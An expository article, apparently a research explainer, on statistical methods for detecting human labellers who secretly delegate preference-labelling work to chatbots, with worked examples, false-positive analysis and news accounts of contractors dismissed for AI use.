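Coarser scales also remove evidence. Li and colleagues merged HelpSteer3's three degrees of preference on each side into one, leaving only "first", "tie" and "second", and F1 fell from 72.9% to 57.7%. In the formula, going from seven possible scores to three cuts $\log S$ by 44%. The basic Bradley-Terry loss uses only a plain choice between two answers, which has two possible values. A requester can still collect degrees of preference for detection and discard them before training.

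But honest people also use scales differently. In HelpSteer3, preferences from Scale AI's labellers cluster around "better", while those from Translated's cluster near the middle. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its workers, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. A detector trained on one contractor's labellers could misclassify the other's normal ratings as AI-written.

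Most worryingly, detection gets worse when the machine judgments come from a mixture of chatbots. In the main results, they came from one model at a time. When Li and colleagues mixed judgments from several models, up to ten, in both the training and the test data, F1 on HelpSteer2 dropped from 99.8% to as low as 66.9%. The drop was relatively small for NeurIPS reviews, where the models seem to share more of their biases. A requester's labellers may well use half a dozen different chatbots. The requester could train a separate detector for each chatbot and flag anyone whose judgments resemble those of any of them, but every additional detector raises the risk of flagging an honest labeller by mistake.

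A new labelling project also starts with few examples. With only 60 training examples from peer reviews, J-Detector scored 64.4%, a detector that read the written comments scored 67.2%, and the two combined scored 74.6%. In another test, where 15% of the reviews had no text, the combination scored 99.3% and the text detector alone scored 90.5%. The scores that labellers give can therefore improve detection even when they also write reasons. As with written reasons, human examples are harder to get than machine ones. If some of Nvidia's labellers ignored its ban on language models, the "human" training data already contain AI-written labels.

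### How many labels it takes

To calculate the effect of a single tendency, suppose that people choose the longer answer 55% of the time and a chatbot chooses it 65%. The assumed rate for people is not far from Nvidia's data, in which Wang, Dong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between people's helpfulness scores and answer length. That would correspond to a rate of about 53% if scores and lengths were both normally distributed.

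A choice of the longer answer is then 0.65/0.55, or 1.18, times as likely from the chatbot as from a person. A choice of the shorter one is 0.35/0.45, or 0.78, times as likely. To combine many labels, the detector multiplies these ratios, or equivalently adds their logarithms. For a labeller who delegates everything, the average gain per label is

$$0.65 \ln\frac{0.65}{0.55} + 0.35 \ln\frac{0.35}{0.45} \approx 0.021 \text{ nats}$$

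A nat is a unit of information like the bit, but based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Labels that are 100 times as likely under full delegation as under honest work provide $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, of evidence for delegation. Getting that much evidence takes about 223 labels on average. In that many labels, the delegating labeller would typically choose the longer answer 145 times and an honest person 123 times.

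Luck still makes a large difference after 223 labels. Only about half of the delegating labellers would have reached the 100-to-1 ratio by then, and about 5% would still look more human than machine. About 0.2% of honest labellers would have reached the ratio by chance.

When the labeller delegates half of the labels, the longer answer is chosen 60% of the time. The evidence per label falls to 0.0051 nats, and the detector needs about 904 labels. Halving the gap $\Delta$ from 0.10 to 0.05 roughly quadruples the number of labels needed because Li and colleagues' formula depends on the square of $\Delta$.

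Even 904 is optimistic, because it applies only if the detector tests specifically for half delegation. A detector that compares only full delegation with none would gain nothing from more labels, because at a rate of 60% the evidence for a machine and the evidence for a person cancel almost exactly. J-Detector may have a similar problem, since each of its training groups is entirely human or entirely machine, but Li and colleagues do not appear to have tested mixed groups. The requester could instead estimate the delegation share, as the Author Spamicity Model estimates a reviewer's hidden tendency to spam.

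Using three independent tendencies of the same strength would reduce the number of labels needed from 223 to about 74. But many of J-Detector's features partly measure the same thing, because longer answers usually also have more lists, more paragraphs and more complicated sentences. An answer's position on the screen is more likely to provide independent evidence, because the requester can randomise it. Nvidia's labellers showed almost no preference for the first or second position, averaging −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3. Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe a larger position bias in language-model judges.

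### When honest people also like long answers

The calculation above treats all honest labellers as identical, but some people like thorough answers and will choose the longer one well over 55% of the time without help from a chatbot. Suppose personal rates average 55%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The threshold that flagged about 0.2% of honest labellers after 223 labels would now flag about 5%. In a workforce of 1,000 in which 50 people delegate all their labelling to a chatbot, it would catch about 26 of them and wrongly flag about 48 others.

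Collecting more labels removes chance variation but not the differences between people. At these rates, about 2% of honest labellers really do choose the longer answer at least 65% of the time, and no amount of data would separate them from the chatbot on this measure. The formula for detectability doesn't account for these differences. It assumes one human distribution, and its value always approaches 1 as the group grows. Grouping labels from many people would also hide the problem, because individual tastes partly cancel out within each group.

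A requester can reduce the problem by comparing each labeller's choices with their own earlier ones. Someone with a lasting preference for long answers will show it from the first day, whereas someone who starts delegating to an AI in the third week may change abruptly. This method fails for people who delegate from the beginning, and measuring a shift of ten percentage points with any confidence requires hundreds of labels on each side of the change.

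Comparing choices item by item is more specific. An honest person who likes long answers will agree with a chatbot on many pairs for that reason alone, but should still disagree with it on pairs where the chatbot prefers the shorter answer. J-Detector makes this comparison to a limited extent by using verdicts from Qwen3-8B, although a labeller is unlikely to be using that model. Methods that score labellers against each other's answers also compare choices item by item.

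### Stronger models

JD-Bench covers 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Commercial models were generally harder to detect than open ones, and larger models harder than smaller ones from the same family. Reasoning models and models trained as judges were also harder to detect than standard ones. Across all 20 models, detectability fell as a model's score on Chatbot Arena (now called LMArena) rose.

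Li and colleagues conclude that models better aligned with human preferences also judge more like humans. If the trend has continued, the chatbots that labellers use in 2026 are harder to detect than any in the test. By the formula, each halving of the gap between human and machine judgments quadruples the number of labels needed. The claim about 2026 chatbots is an extrapolation, and an Arena score measures how much voters like a model's own answers, which is only indirectly related to how it judges other models' answers.

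More recent work on agreement supports the same conclusion. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models, the newest of them GPT-5.5 from April 2026, and served as the three human coders themselves. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the coders' agreement with one another was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the humans, so even their apparent mistakes followed a human-looking pattern.

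The 165 crowdworkers in the same study agreed with the coders considerably less than the models did. A crowdworker who delegated such a task to a model might therefore stand out for being unusually reliable. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports similar results for an earlier set of models. Of the 54 models it compares with human judges, 23 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and four agreed better than that.

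Two judges can show equal agreement with other raters and still be distinguishable. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one human rater at a time with GPT-4o mini and measured whether agreement within the group changed. For film ratings it stayed at 0.199, and the model passed their statistical test for blending in. But people agree so little about films that even random ratings lowered the figure only to 0.164. On the truthfulness of political statements, average agreement barely changed, yet the model failed the test. It also avoided the labels "true" and "false" and chose the middle of the scale more than people did. A detector could use that pattern even though it hardly affects average agreement.

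Models from 2026 still show patterns of this kind. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports how ten models marked answers to questions as correct or incorrect under various prompts. Accuracy was between 92.7% and 98.3% for every combination of model and prompt, and all the judges agreed on most items. But on items where the judges almost agreed, GPT-5.5 was never lenient and Gemini 3.7 Flash always was. More detailed prompts made nine of the ten models stricter.

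So a detector trained on one model's tendencies may fail on another model, or on the same model with a different prompt, and a requester rarely knows what prompt a labeller used. Preference labels also largely hide leniency, because a judge that is equally generous to both answers rates both higher but makes the same choice between them. This is another reason separate ratings of each answer reveal more than a single comparison.

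No independent replication of J-Detector appears to have been published. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes it as reliable across several datasets, but this repeats the original results. To use the method, a requester would need to run current chatbots on the project's own items under several plausible prompts, and repeat this whenever labellers moved to a new model. They would also need many labels from each of many people known to work without AI, because averaging scores in a benchmark hides how much honest labellers differ.

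## Checking labellers against each other and against known answers

Requesters were checking paid workers' answers against known answers or other workers' answers long before chatbots existed. These checks need only the workers' choices and, unlike J-Detector, need no training examples of human and machine judging. But requesters developed them mainly to catch careless work, and a labeller who delegates to a chatbot may pass them more easily than an honest one.

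### Gold questions

A gold question is an item whose right answer the requester already knows, mixed in with ordinary items to check labellers. This is simple when the task is to say whether a photo shows a cat. But many preference questions have no right answer, and a labeller who picks the unexpected option may just have different tastes. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that gold questions for preference labels need near-certain answers. They should also look like ordinary items, because labellers who can spot them can answer only those carefully.

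They find such items cheaply with a reward model, which estimates the probability that people will prefer the first answer in each pair. The requester keeps the pairs where this probability is furthest from 50%. They tested this with the Skywork reward model on six preference datasets. For the tenth of pairs with probabilities furthest from 50%, the model's prediction matched the human choice more than 90% of the time in most datasets. They suggest that experts could then remove unsuitable candidates, and recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

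An experiment with 90 labellers on Prolific compared gold questions chosen in this way with items that contained an instruction, such as to select the first option. Labellers who got every gold question right were more accurate on the other items than labellers who missed at least one. The gap was larger for the gold questions that looked like ordinary items, so these separated good work from bad more effectively.

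This way of selecting gold questions is a problem for detecting AI-written labels. If a reward model is nearly certain which answer people prefer, a chatbot will probably get it right too. Good gold questions come from items that human labellers agree on, and the text-classification study by Nakamura and colleagues suggests that models also agree more with humans on such items. In the tasks where the human coders were most reliable, the models' average agreement with one coder was about 0.89 on texts where the other two coders agreed, and 0.66 where those two disagreed.

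Suppose honest labellers answer 90% of gold questions as expected, a chatbot answers 98% as expected, and the pass mark is 18 out of 20. About 68% of honest labellers would pass, compared with 99% of those who have the chatbot answer every question. If 10% of the workforce delegated to the chatbot in this way before the test, they would make up 14% of those who passed.

Simpler checks have the same weakness. *A Penny for Your Prompts* notes that language models answer ordinary attention and comprehension questions arguably better than people do. A requester could instead look for items that nearly everyone gets right and chatbots get wrong. Such items may be rare, since models tend to struggle with the same cases as people. The requester would also have to find new ones whenever labellers switched to a better model. No published study seems to have tried this with preference labels.

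### Repeated items and expert checks

Showing a labeller the same item twice requires no known answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this check with having an expert label some of the same items. They assume that a labeller considers each item carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. The chance that the labeller gives the same answer both times is then

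$$P(\text{same answer twice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where $\delta$ allows for careful people who change their minds. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a fully careful labeller repeats 95% of their choices and a coin-flipper repeats 50%.

The chance of agreeing with the expert has a similar form:

$$P(\text{agrees with expert}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

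Here $p$ and $p_e$ are the probabilities that a careful labeller and the expert choose the first answer, and $\bar{c}$ is the average of $c$ over all items. If both probabilities are 70% on every item, $\bar{c}$ is 0.16. A careful labeller then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, while a coin-flipper agrees 50% of the time, a gap of eight percentage points instead of 45. The paper's bounds on the estimation error imply that the expert check would need roughly 30 times as many items to measure $\eta$ equally well.

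Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated how many items an expert would have to inspect in four real preference datasets. In three of them, even an ideal test, given the true preference probabilities, needed between 100 and 500 items per labeller to reach reasonable error rates. The fourth dataset required far fewer because most of its choices were clear. They point out that a requester who could afford to have experts inspect several hundred labels per labeller every week could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

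Repeated items therefore look like an efficient check as long as careless labellers choose at random, but a chatbot doesn't. If a chatbot gave the same answer 97% of the time, the formula would put the labeller's $\eta$ at 1.04, higher than a perfectly careful person's. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models were often more consistent annotators than people. A strict consistency rule would mostly remove honest labellers who waver on close calls.

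Both papers also analyse how a requester should pay labellers based on these checks. They use a principal-agent model from economics, in which the requester sets the pay rule and the labeller then chooses the level of effort that suits them best. If labellers earn a bonus for reaching a pass mark, they have no reason to do much better than the mark. As the requester checks more items, luck matters less, so labellers can safely aim closer to the mark. The requester's loss, compared with an ideal case in which effort is visible, therefore shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for $n$ checked items. If pay instead rises steadily with the score, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Going from 100 to 400 checked items would cut the loss to 44% of its former size with a pass mark, and to 25% with pay that rises steadily with the score.

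In these models, labellers who put in less effort produce labels that look worse. A chatbot would let them save effort and still score well, so a bonus for consistency or for correct answers to gold questions could pay people to delegate the work to a chatbot.

### Agreement with the majority

When several people label each item, the requester can score each labeller by how often they agree with the majority. At the rates assumed earlier, chatbot users would rank above honest labellers, because they pick the more popular answer more often.

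Labellers who copy a chatbot can also change the majority answer. Suppose a chatbot chooses an answer that only 30% of honest people prefer. If five honest people label the item, that answer wins the vote 16% of the time. If two of the five copy the chatbot, it wins 66% of the time, and a check against the majority then marks honest people as wrong for choosing the answer most honest people prefer.

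The copiers need not all use the same chatbot. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

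$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

If nine labellers each asked a different one of these models and all gave the same answer, their agreement would be worth little more than two independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, so the problem is likely to grow as chatbots improve. Both results come from questions with known answers, so the correlation may be different for preference labels.

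To test whether GPT-4o mini could blend into a group of annotators, He and colleagues measured how replacing one person with the model changed Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. They recalculated it on 300 random samples of 40 items each. To decide how large a change was negligible, they took two separate groups of people, measured how far their agreement scores differed, and based the margin on that difference. The model passes if the test shows that the change it causes is smaller than this margin.

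The model passed the test on film ratings (p = 0.004) but failed it on the truthfulness of political statements (p = 0.155). The failure doesn't mean the model stood out from the people, as average agreement on the statements was 0.098 among people and 0.100 with the model in the group. The test had not shown this difference to be negligible, partly because the margin itself was very uncertain. The exact p-values for films mean little, because they tended to fall as He and colleagues drew more samples from the same 100 items, which added no new data.

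The political example also shows that one random labeller is hard to notice in a large group. Replacing one of the 43 annotators with random labels lowered agreement only from 0.098 to 0.090. He and colleagues derive that the effect of a single replacement shrinks in proportion to the size of the group. Their test is useful for deciding whether a model could replace a person, but a requester can't use it to identify which labeller is a machine.

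### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives a careless labeller as much weight as a careful one. The Dawid-Skene model, which dates from 1979, estimates each labeller's error rates together with the true answers. It gives every labeller $i$ a table $\Gamma^i$, whose entry $\Gamma^i_{y,x}$ is the probability that they report $x$ when the truth is $y$. If the tables were known, the probability of each possible true answer to an item would be

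$$P(y \mid x_1,\dots,x_K) \propto \pi(y)\prod_{i=1}^{K}\Gamma^i_{y,x_i}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is how common answer $y$ is overall. On a two-way choice, this works like a weighted vote. A labeller who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.2, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the more reliable labeller outvotes two of the others.

The software has to estimate both the labellers' error rates and the correct answers. It can start by treating the majority choice as correct, estimate each labeller's error rates from that, use those rates to re-estimate the correct answers, and repeat until the estimates stabilize. A requester can then rank labellers by their estimated accuracy. For preference labels, the "correct" answer is at best the one that most careful people would choose.

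Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, given the true answer, labellers make mistakes independently. Copying breaks this assumption. Suppose three of ten labellers use the same chatbot and nearly always give the same answer, while two honest labellers agree only 58% of the time. The model cannot represent copying, so it attributes the three labellers' agreement to their being nearly always right. It then uses their choices as its estimate of the truth and counts honest disagreement with them as error.

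Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, study this failure in panels of language models. They construct a case with three judges where the usual method is almost certain of the wrong answer, even though it uses each judge's exact error rates. They also prove that in some cases where every judge is better than chance, a method that assumes independence keeps making a fixed share of errors however many judges vote, while one that models the dependence makes almost none.

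Their remedy adds a number for each pair of judges that measures how strongly the two tend to vote together. The resulting model predicted the correct labels better than the older methods on three real tasks (relevance, toxicity and summaries). A requester could in principle fit the same model to paid labellers and look for pairs with unusually high numbers. That would require pairs who have labelled many of the same items, and under random assignment two labellers may share only one.

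### Peer prediction with reference labels

Peer prediction scores a labeller by how informative their answers are about other labellers' answers, so it doesn't need known right answers. The basic version takes how often two labellers agree on the same item and subtracts how often their answers to different items would be expected to match. The subtraction keeps labellers from scoring well by always giving the most common answer. If 5% of comments are toxic, two labellers who mark everything "not toxic" agree on every comment, but their answers to different comments also always match, so they score 0.

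This doesn't stop people who copy a chatbot, because their answers vary with the item. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, adapts peer prediction to remove agreement a chatbot could have produced. The calculation for each pair of labellers is as follows.

1. The requester obtains reference labels for the items from a language model.
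2. The software sorts the items into groups with the same reference label.
3. Within each group, it measures how often the two labellers agree on the same item.
4. It subtracts how often one labeller's answer to an item matches the other's answer to a different item in the same group.
5. It averages the results over the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

A labeller's final score is the average over their peers. For a choice between two answers, the score of a pair is

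$$S_{ij} = \sum_z P(z)\Big[P(\text{agree on the same item} \mid z) - P(\text{agree across different items} \mid z)\Big]$$

where $z$ is the reference label. On a scale with more steps, the method counts two labels as agreeing if that combination occurs on the same item more often than chance would produce. "A is slightly better" and "A is clearly better" can therefore count as agreement.

For example, suppose two labellers copy similar chatbots, and each reports "A" for 95% of the items whose reference label is "A", independently of the other. They agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of the items they share in this group. Their labels match just as often when one labeller's label for an item is compared with the other's label for a different item in the group, so their score is 0.

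Two other labellers do their own work, and each is right 85% of the time. The correct label is "A" for 70% of the items. The two labellers agree on the same item when both are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.85^2 + 0.15^2$, or 74.5%, of the time. Each reports "A" on 64% of the items, so their labels on different items agree $0.64^2 + 0.36^2$, or 53.9%, of the time. Their score is the difference between these two rates, about 0.21.

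The result here depends on sorting by reference label. For the next table, we assume that the reference label is "A" for half of the whole dataset and "B" for the other half, with the same error rates in both groups.

| Pair | Agree on the same item | Score without sorting | Score with sorting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two copiers | 90.5% | 0.41 | 0 |
| Two honest labellers | 74.5% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
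| One copier, one honest labeller | 62.6% | 0.13 | 0 |

Without sorting, the copiers look like the best labellers in the project. Sorting removes their credit for anything the requester could have got directly from the reference model. Honest labellers keep most of their score because they still agree with each other on items where the model is wrong.

A low score does not prove copying. A labeller who delegates half of their labels to a chatbot at random would score about 0.10 with an honest peer, but so would one who never uses a chatbot and is right only 67.5% of the time. A careful person with unusual tastes would also get a low score, because their answers are less useful for predicting what others chose.

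### The test on preference comparisons

The researchers tested the method on 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers, rated on a five-step scale. Two regular labellers and two experts, all recruited through Prolific, had judged each comparison. Nobody knew whether any of these labellers had cheated, so the researchers treated the original labels as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheaters.

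Up to 20% of the labellers became copiers, who submitted a language model's choice on every item. Up to another 20% answered at random, and up to another 20% gave the dataset's most common label on 90% of items. The reference labels came from a separate run of the same model the copiers used. The table shows the average AUC for telling all three kinds of cheater from the original labellers.

| Model the copiers used | Simple agreement | Agreement only where it departs from the reference label | Peer prediction without reference labels | Dawid-Skene | Peer prediction with reference labels |
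| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

With GPT-4, the method had an AUC of 0.85, against 0.65–0.70 for the four alternatives. Its results also varied much less between trials. In the worst tenth of trials, its AUC was 0.77 or lower, compared with 0.40–0.45 or lower for the alternatives, which is worse than guessing.

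With the other four models, however, Dawid-Skene did as well or better, probably because these weaker models often disagreed with people, so their users stood out as bad labellers. Only GPT-4 was good enough to pass as a good labeller. The chatbots available in 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4, so the first row is the most relevant to a requester today, though it may be too optimistic.

An AUC of 0.85 is better than J-Detector's result on preference labels, but the two tests are hard to compare because this one gave the detector about 180 labels per person instead of four and included random clickers among the cheaters. If the suspicion scores of honest labellers and cheaters followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest labellers would catch about 43% of cheaters. Some of the original labellers scored lower than the average cheater. The researchers suggest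 that these people may have had unusually difficult items or may also have been cheating, in which case the true accuracy would be somewhat higher than measured.

The test used only simulated behaviour. Every copier delegated all of their labels to the same model, with the same prompt, and never corrected the model's choices.

### Overlapping labellers and similar reference labels

The method needs at least two labels on the same item, and every item in the preference dataset had four. If random assignment leaves each pair of labellers with about one shared item, the software has to pool each labeller's comparisons with many peers. In the worked example, roughly 20 comparisons would put an honest labeller's expected score two standard errors above zero, but real labellers vary more than those in the example.

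Reference labels cost little by comparison, and the requester may not need them for every item. In nearly all the tests, reference labels for half the items were enough to beat peer prediction without them.

Choosing the right reference model is harder. Before any correction, GPT-4's preference labels shared more information with people's labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. Sorting by GPT-4's own labels removed enough of this shared information for the human pairs to score higher. When the reference labels came from a different model, much of the agreement between people and labellers who copied GPT-4 often remained, which raised the copiers' scores.

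A requester usually doesn't know which chatbot labellers use, so the researchers propose calculating the score with several reference models and keeping each labeller's lowest result. This worked well when the copiers chose between two models and the requester had reference labels from both. Each additional model would give honest labellers another chance of scoring low through bad luck.

The researchers worry less about labellers who each copy from a different model, because they expect such people to disagree with everyone and look like outliers. That was reasonable for the models they tested, but Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agree with careful people about as well as those people agree with one another. Labellers who each used a different strong model might therefore not look like outliers.

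### Assumptions and blended answers

The paper's strongest guarantee is that no strategy involving a chatbot can score noticeably higher than honest work. This guarantee assumes that a copier's answer reveals almost nothing more about the truth once the reference label is known, and that one copier's answer reveals almost nothing about another's once both the truth and the reference label are known. The researchers tested both assumptions on real data with five language models and found that neither generally holds.

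A small change to the worked example shows how the second can fail. Suppose the copiers' chatbot always says "A" on 90% of the items in the group but chooses each answer half the time on the other 10%. Each copier still reports "A" on 95% of items. But their answers other than "A" now all fall on the same difficult items, so they agree on 95% of shared items, compared with 90.5% when their answers to different items are compared. Their score rises from 0 to 0.045, although neither has done any work.

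The researchers therefore offer a weaker guarantee that covers only what they call naive strategies. On each item, a naive labeller either reports their own judgment or submits something that doesn't depend on it, such as the chatbot's choice. Honest work then scores highest as long as two honest labellers' answers share more information, beyond the reference label, than the answers of two copiers or of a copier and an honest labeller.

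This condition held in every test where the copiers and the requester used the same model, except the test of GPT-4 on the preference data. There, two sets of GPT-4 labels shared 0.256 units of information beyond the reference label, compared with 0.225 for two people. The method still reached an average AUC of 0.85 across all three kinds of cheater in that test, presumably in part because most of the copiers' peers were honest. If many labellers on a project used such a model, the method would compare them with one another more often, and their scores would rise.

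Even where the weaker guarantee applies, it doesn't cover a labeller who forms an opinion, looks at the chatbot's answer and combines the two. The researchers construct a case in which two labellers each choose one answer only when both their own judgment and the chatbot favour it, and otherwise choose the other. For one choice of numbers, the blended answers score 14% higher than honest ones, because each source is reliable where the other is noisy.

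Many AI-assisted labels probably come about in a similar way. For example, a labeller may trust their own view on most items but defer to the chatbot when unsure. Such a person contributes real judgment, so a high score may be partly deserved. But the requester can't tell from the score how often the chatbot changed the labeller's mind, and the researchers leave separating harmful cheating from productive collaboration to future work.

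## Deciding whom to exclude, and how labellers respond

Each detection method gives the requester a suspicion score for every labeller, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be to justify acting on it. Leaving a person's labels out of the training data costs the requester some money. Dismissing a labeller should require better evidence, because a mistake takes away an honest worker's income.

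### From a suspicion score to a decision

Suppose a project has 10,000 labellers and 10% of them delegate. A detector that catches 80% of delegators and has a 5% false positive rate will flag 800 of the 1,000 delegators and 450 of the 9,000 honest labellers, so more than a third of the people flagged will be honest. If the false positive rate were 1% and the catch rate stayed the same, the detector would flag only 90 honest labellers, about one in ten of the people flagged.

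The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{delegator} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

$\pi$ is the share of labellers who delegate, $t$ is the share of delegators that the detector catches, and $f$ is its false positive rate. Before the test, the odds that a labeller delegates are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies these odds by $t/f = 80/5 = 16$, which raises the probability to 64%. With a false positive rate of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds by 80 and raises the probability to 90%.

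A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate but usually leaves more delegators undetected. The next table assumes that suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width. Its last two rows use an AUC of 0.85, which peer prediction with reference labels reached on preference comparisons when the simulated copiers used GPT-4.

| Detector and threshold | Delegators flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
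| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 80% at a 5% false positive rate | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| Same detector, threshold raised to 1% | about 560 | 90 | 86% |
| AUC of 0.85, threshold at 5% | about 430 | 450 | 49% |
| AUC of 0.85, threshold at 1% | about 195 | 90 | 68% |

The 80% detector is already better than any that researchers have demonstrated on preference labels written by a strong chatbot. The results also depend on the share of labellers who delegate, which requesters don't know. If that share were 2% instead of 10%, the 80% detector would flag 160 delegators and 490 honest people at the 5% threshold, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

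How sure a requester should be depends on what each mistake costs. If $C$ is the cost of dismissing an honest labeller and $K$ the cost of keeping a delegator, dismissal makes sense only when the probability of delegation exceeds

$$\frac{C}{C+K}$$

If a requester thinks dismissing an honest person is four times as bad as keeping a delegator, dismissal is justified only when the probability that the person is delegating is above 80%. A flag that implies a 64% probability falls short of that threshold, but it may justify giving the person more overlapping items or temporarily setting their labels aside.

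Repeated testing wrongly flags more honest labellers. With a false positive rate of 1% and a new, independent test every week, about 3,550 of the 9,000 honest labellers would be flagged at least once in 50 weeks. If the detector instead tends to flag the same honest people each time, it flags fewer people overall but flags them repeatedly.

### When several signals agree

A second detector can remove many of the false accusations. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first (80% and 5%) and the requester acts only if both flag a person. If their errors are independent, they jointly flag 640 delegators and about 23 honest people, and 97% of the accusations are correct. But if half of the honest people who fail the first test also fail the second, 225 honest people remain and the figure drops to 74%. Two detectors that always make the same mistakes are no better than one. (Acting when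 either detector flags someone would catch 960 delegators, along with nearly 880 honest people.)

Detectors are likely to share errors because one innocent habit can trigger several of them. For example, a labeller who writes English as a second language may use a chatbot to polish each written reason, which produces AI-like wording, pasted text and frequent window switching. If each of these three signals multiplied the odds by 16 and the requester treated them as independent, the calculated probability of delegation would be 99.8%. But the three signals together could be little stronger as evidence than one. A peer prediction score and a typing record probably share fewer errors, because the score is based on what the labeller chose and the record on how they entered text, but no published study seems to have measured this for preference labels.

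Second-language writers are one of several groups at risk of wrongful exclusion. People who dictate their reasons produce text with few keystrokes, and detectors based on choices can misjudge people with unusual tastes. These are inferences from how the detectors work, not measured rates, but they suggest that wrongful exclusions would fall disproportionately on particular kinds of people.

### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

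In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published the most detailed public account of how companies catch people who use AI for this work, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). It draws on internal documents and three anonymous contractors from different OpenAI projects. According to one document, more than ten thousand contractors worked on such projects. Their tasks go beyond preference labels. On one project, hundreds of people read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the answers, for example for flattering the user.

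Two of the three said that companies had dismissed people for using AI. One said that using AI was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off" quickly, and that "tons" had been caught among thousands of workers. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This worker told Cox they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job.

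Some contractors review the work of others, and one of the documents explains how they should look for AI use. They must not run GPTZero or any other detection tool, because such tools "are not reliable". They also must not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation. They look for signs such as repeated words, AI-style punctuation (too many dashes, for example) and very fast work, but should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not tell workers what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. In chat channels, contractors post examples and ask one another whether they are AI, and one contractor says the answer is usually yes.

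The ban on detection tools makes sense for short comments, where GPTZero is weak, but is harder to defend for longer text, where GPTZero did well in Epoch AI's test. The alternative is human judgment, which was little better than guessing in Meng et al.'s experiment. Contractors who read hundreds of answers to the same task may well do better than the participants did. But when they ask their colleagues, a "yes" is just another opinion, and nobody in the channel learns whether it was right.

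Judging the overall pattern of clues is good advice only if the clues are independent. Repeated words and excess dashes can both come from one round of AI polishing, so finding both is little more evidence than finding one.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit language models, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that when it confirms that an expert used AI, "we immediately remove them from the project". The statement includes no criteria for confirming AI use. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

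A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, said they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst answer, in order to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of others rating the same kind of material, but said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". A search for AI use would miss this person. The requester could probably catch them quickly with gold questions if they did it often, because random and deliberately bad choices both stand out on easy items. The most damaging worker in Cox's story is therefore among the easier ones to detect.

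### What workers told New Scientist

A New Scientist investigation from earlier in 2026 found that many people paid to train advanced models use chatbots such as ChatGPT to do their tasks, against company rules, according to an Albanian summary, *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026). A forum user, Infrapink, posted passages that appear to come from the investigation, in which two workers give their side under false names.

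"Alice" feels no guilt about using ChatGPT for training tasks. She thinks it is easy to get away with because anyone who knows the usual marks of AI text can remove them, and "only the sloppiest of users" get caught. "Bob" used AI illicitly on the training platform Outlier and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same. He says management wavered between mild tolerance and an outright ban. One possible motive is that many of these workers are poorly paid, have no full-time contract, and are employed by a third party instead of the AI company.

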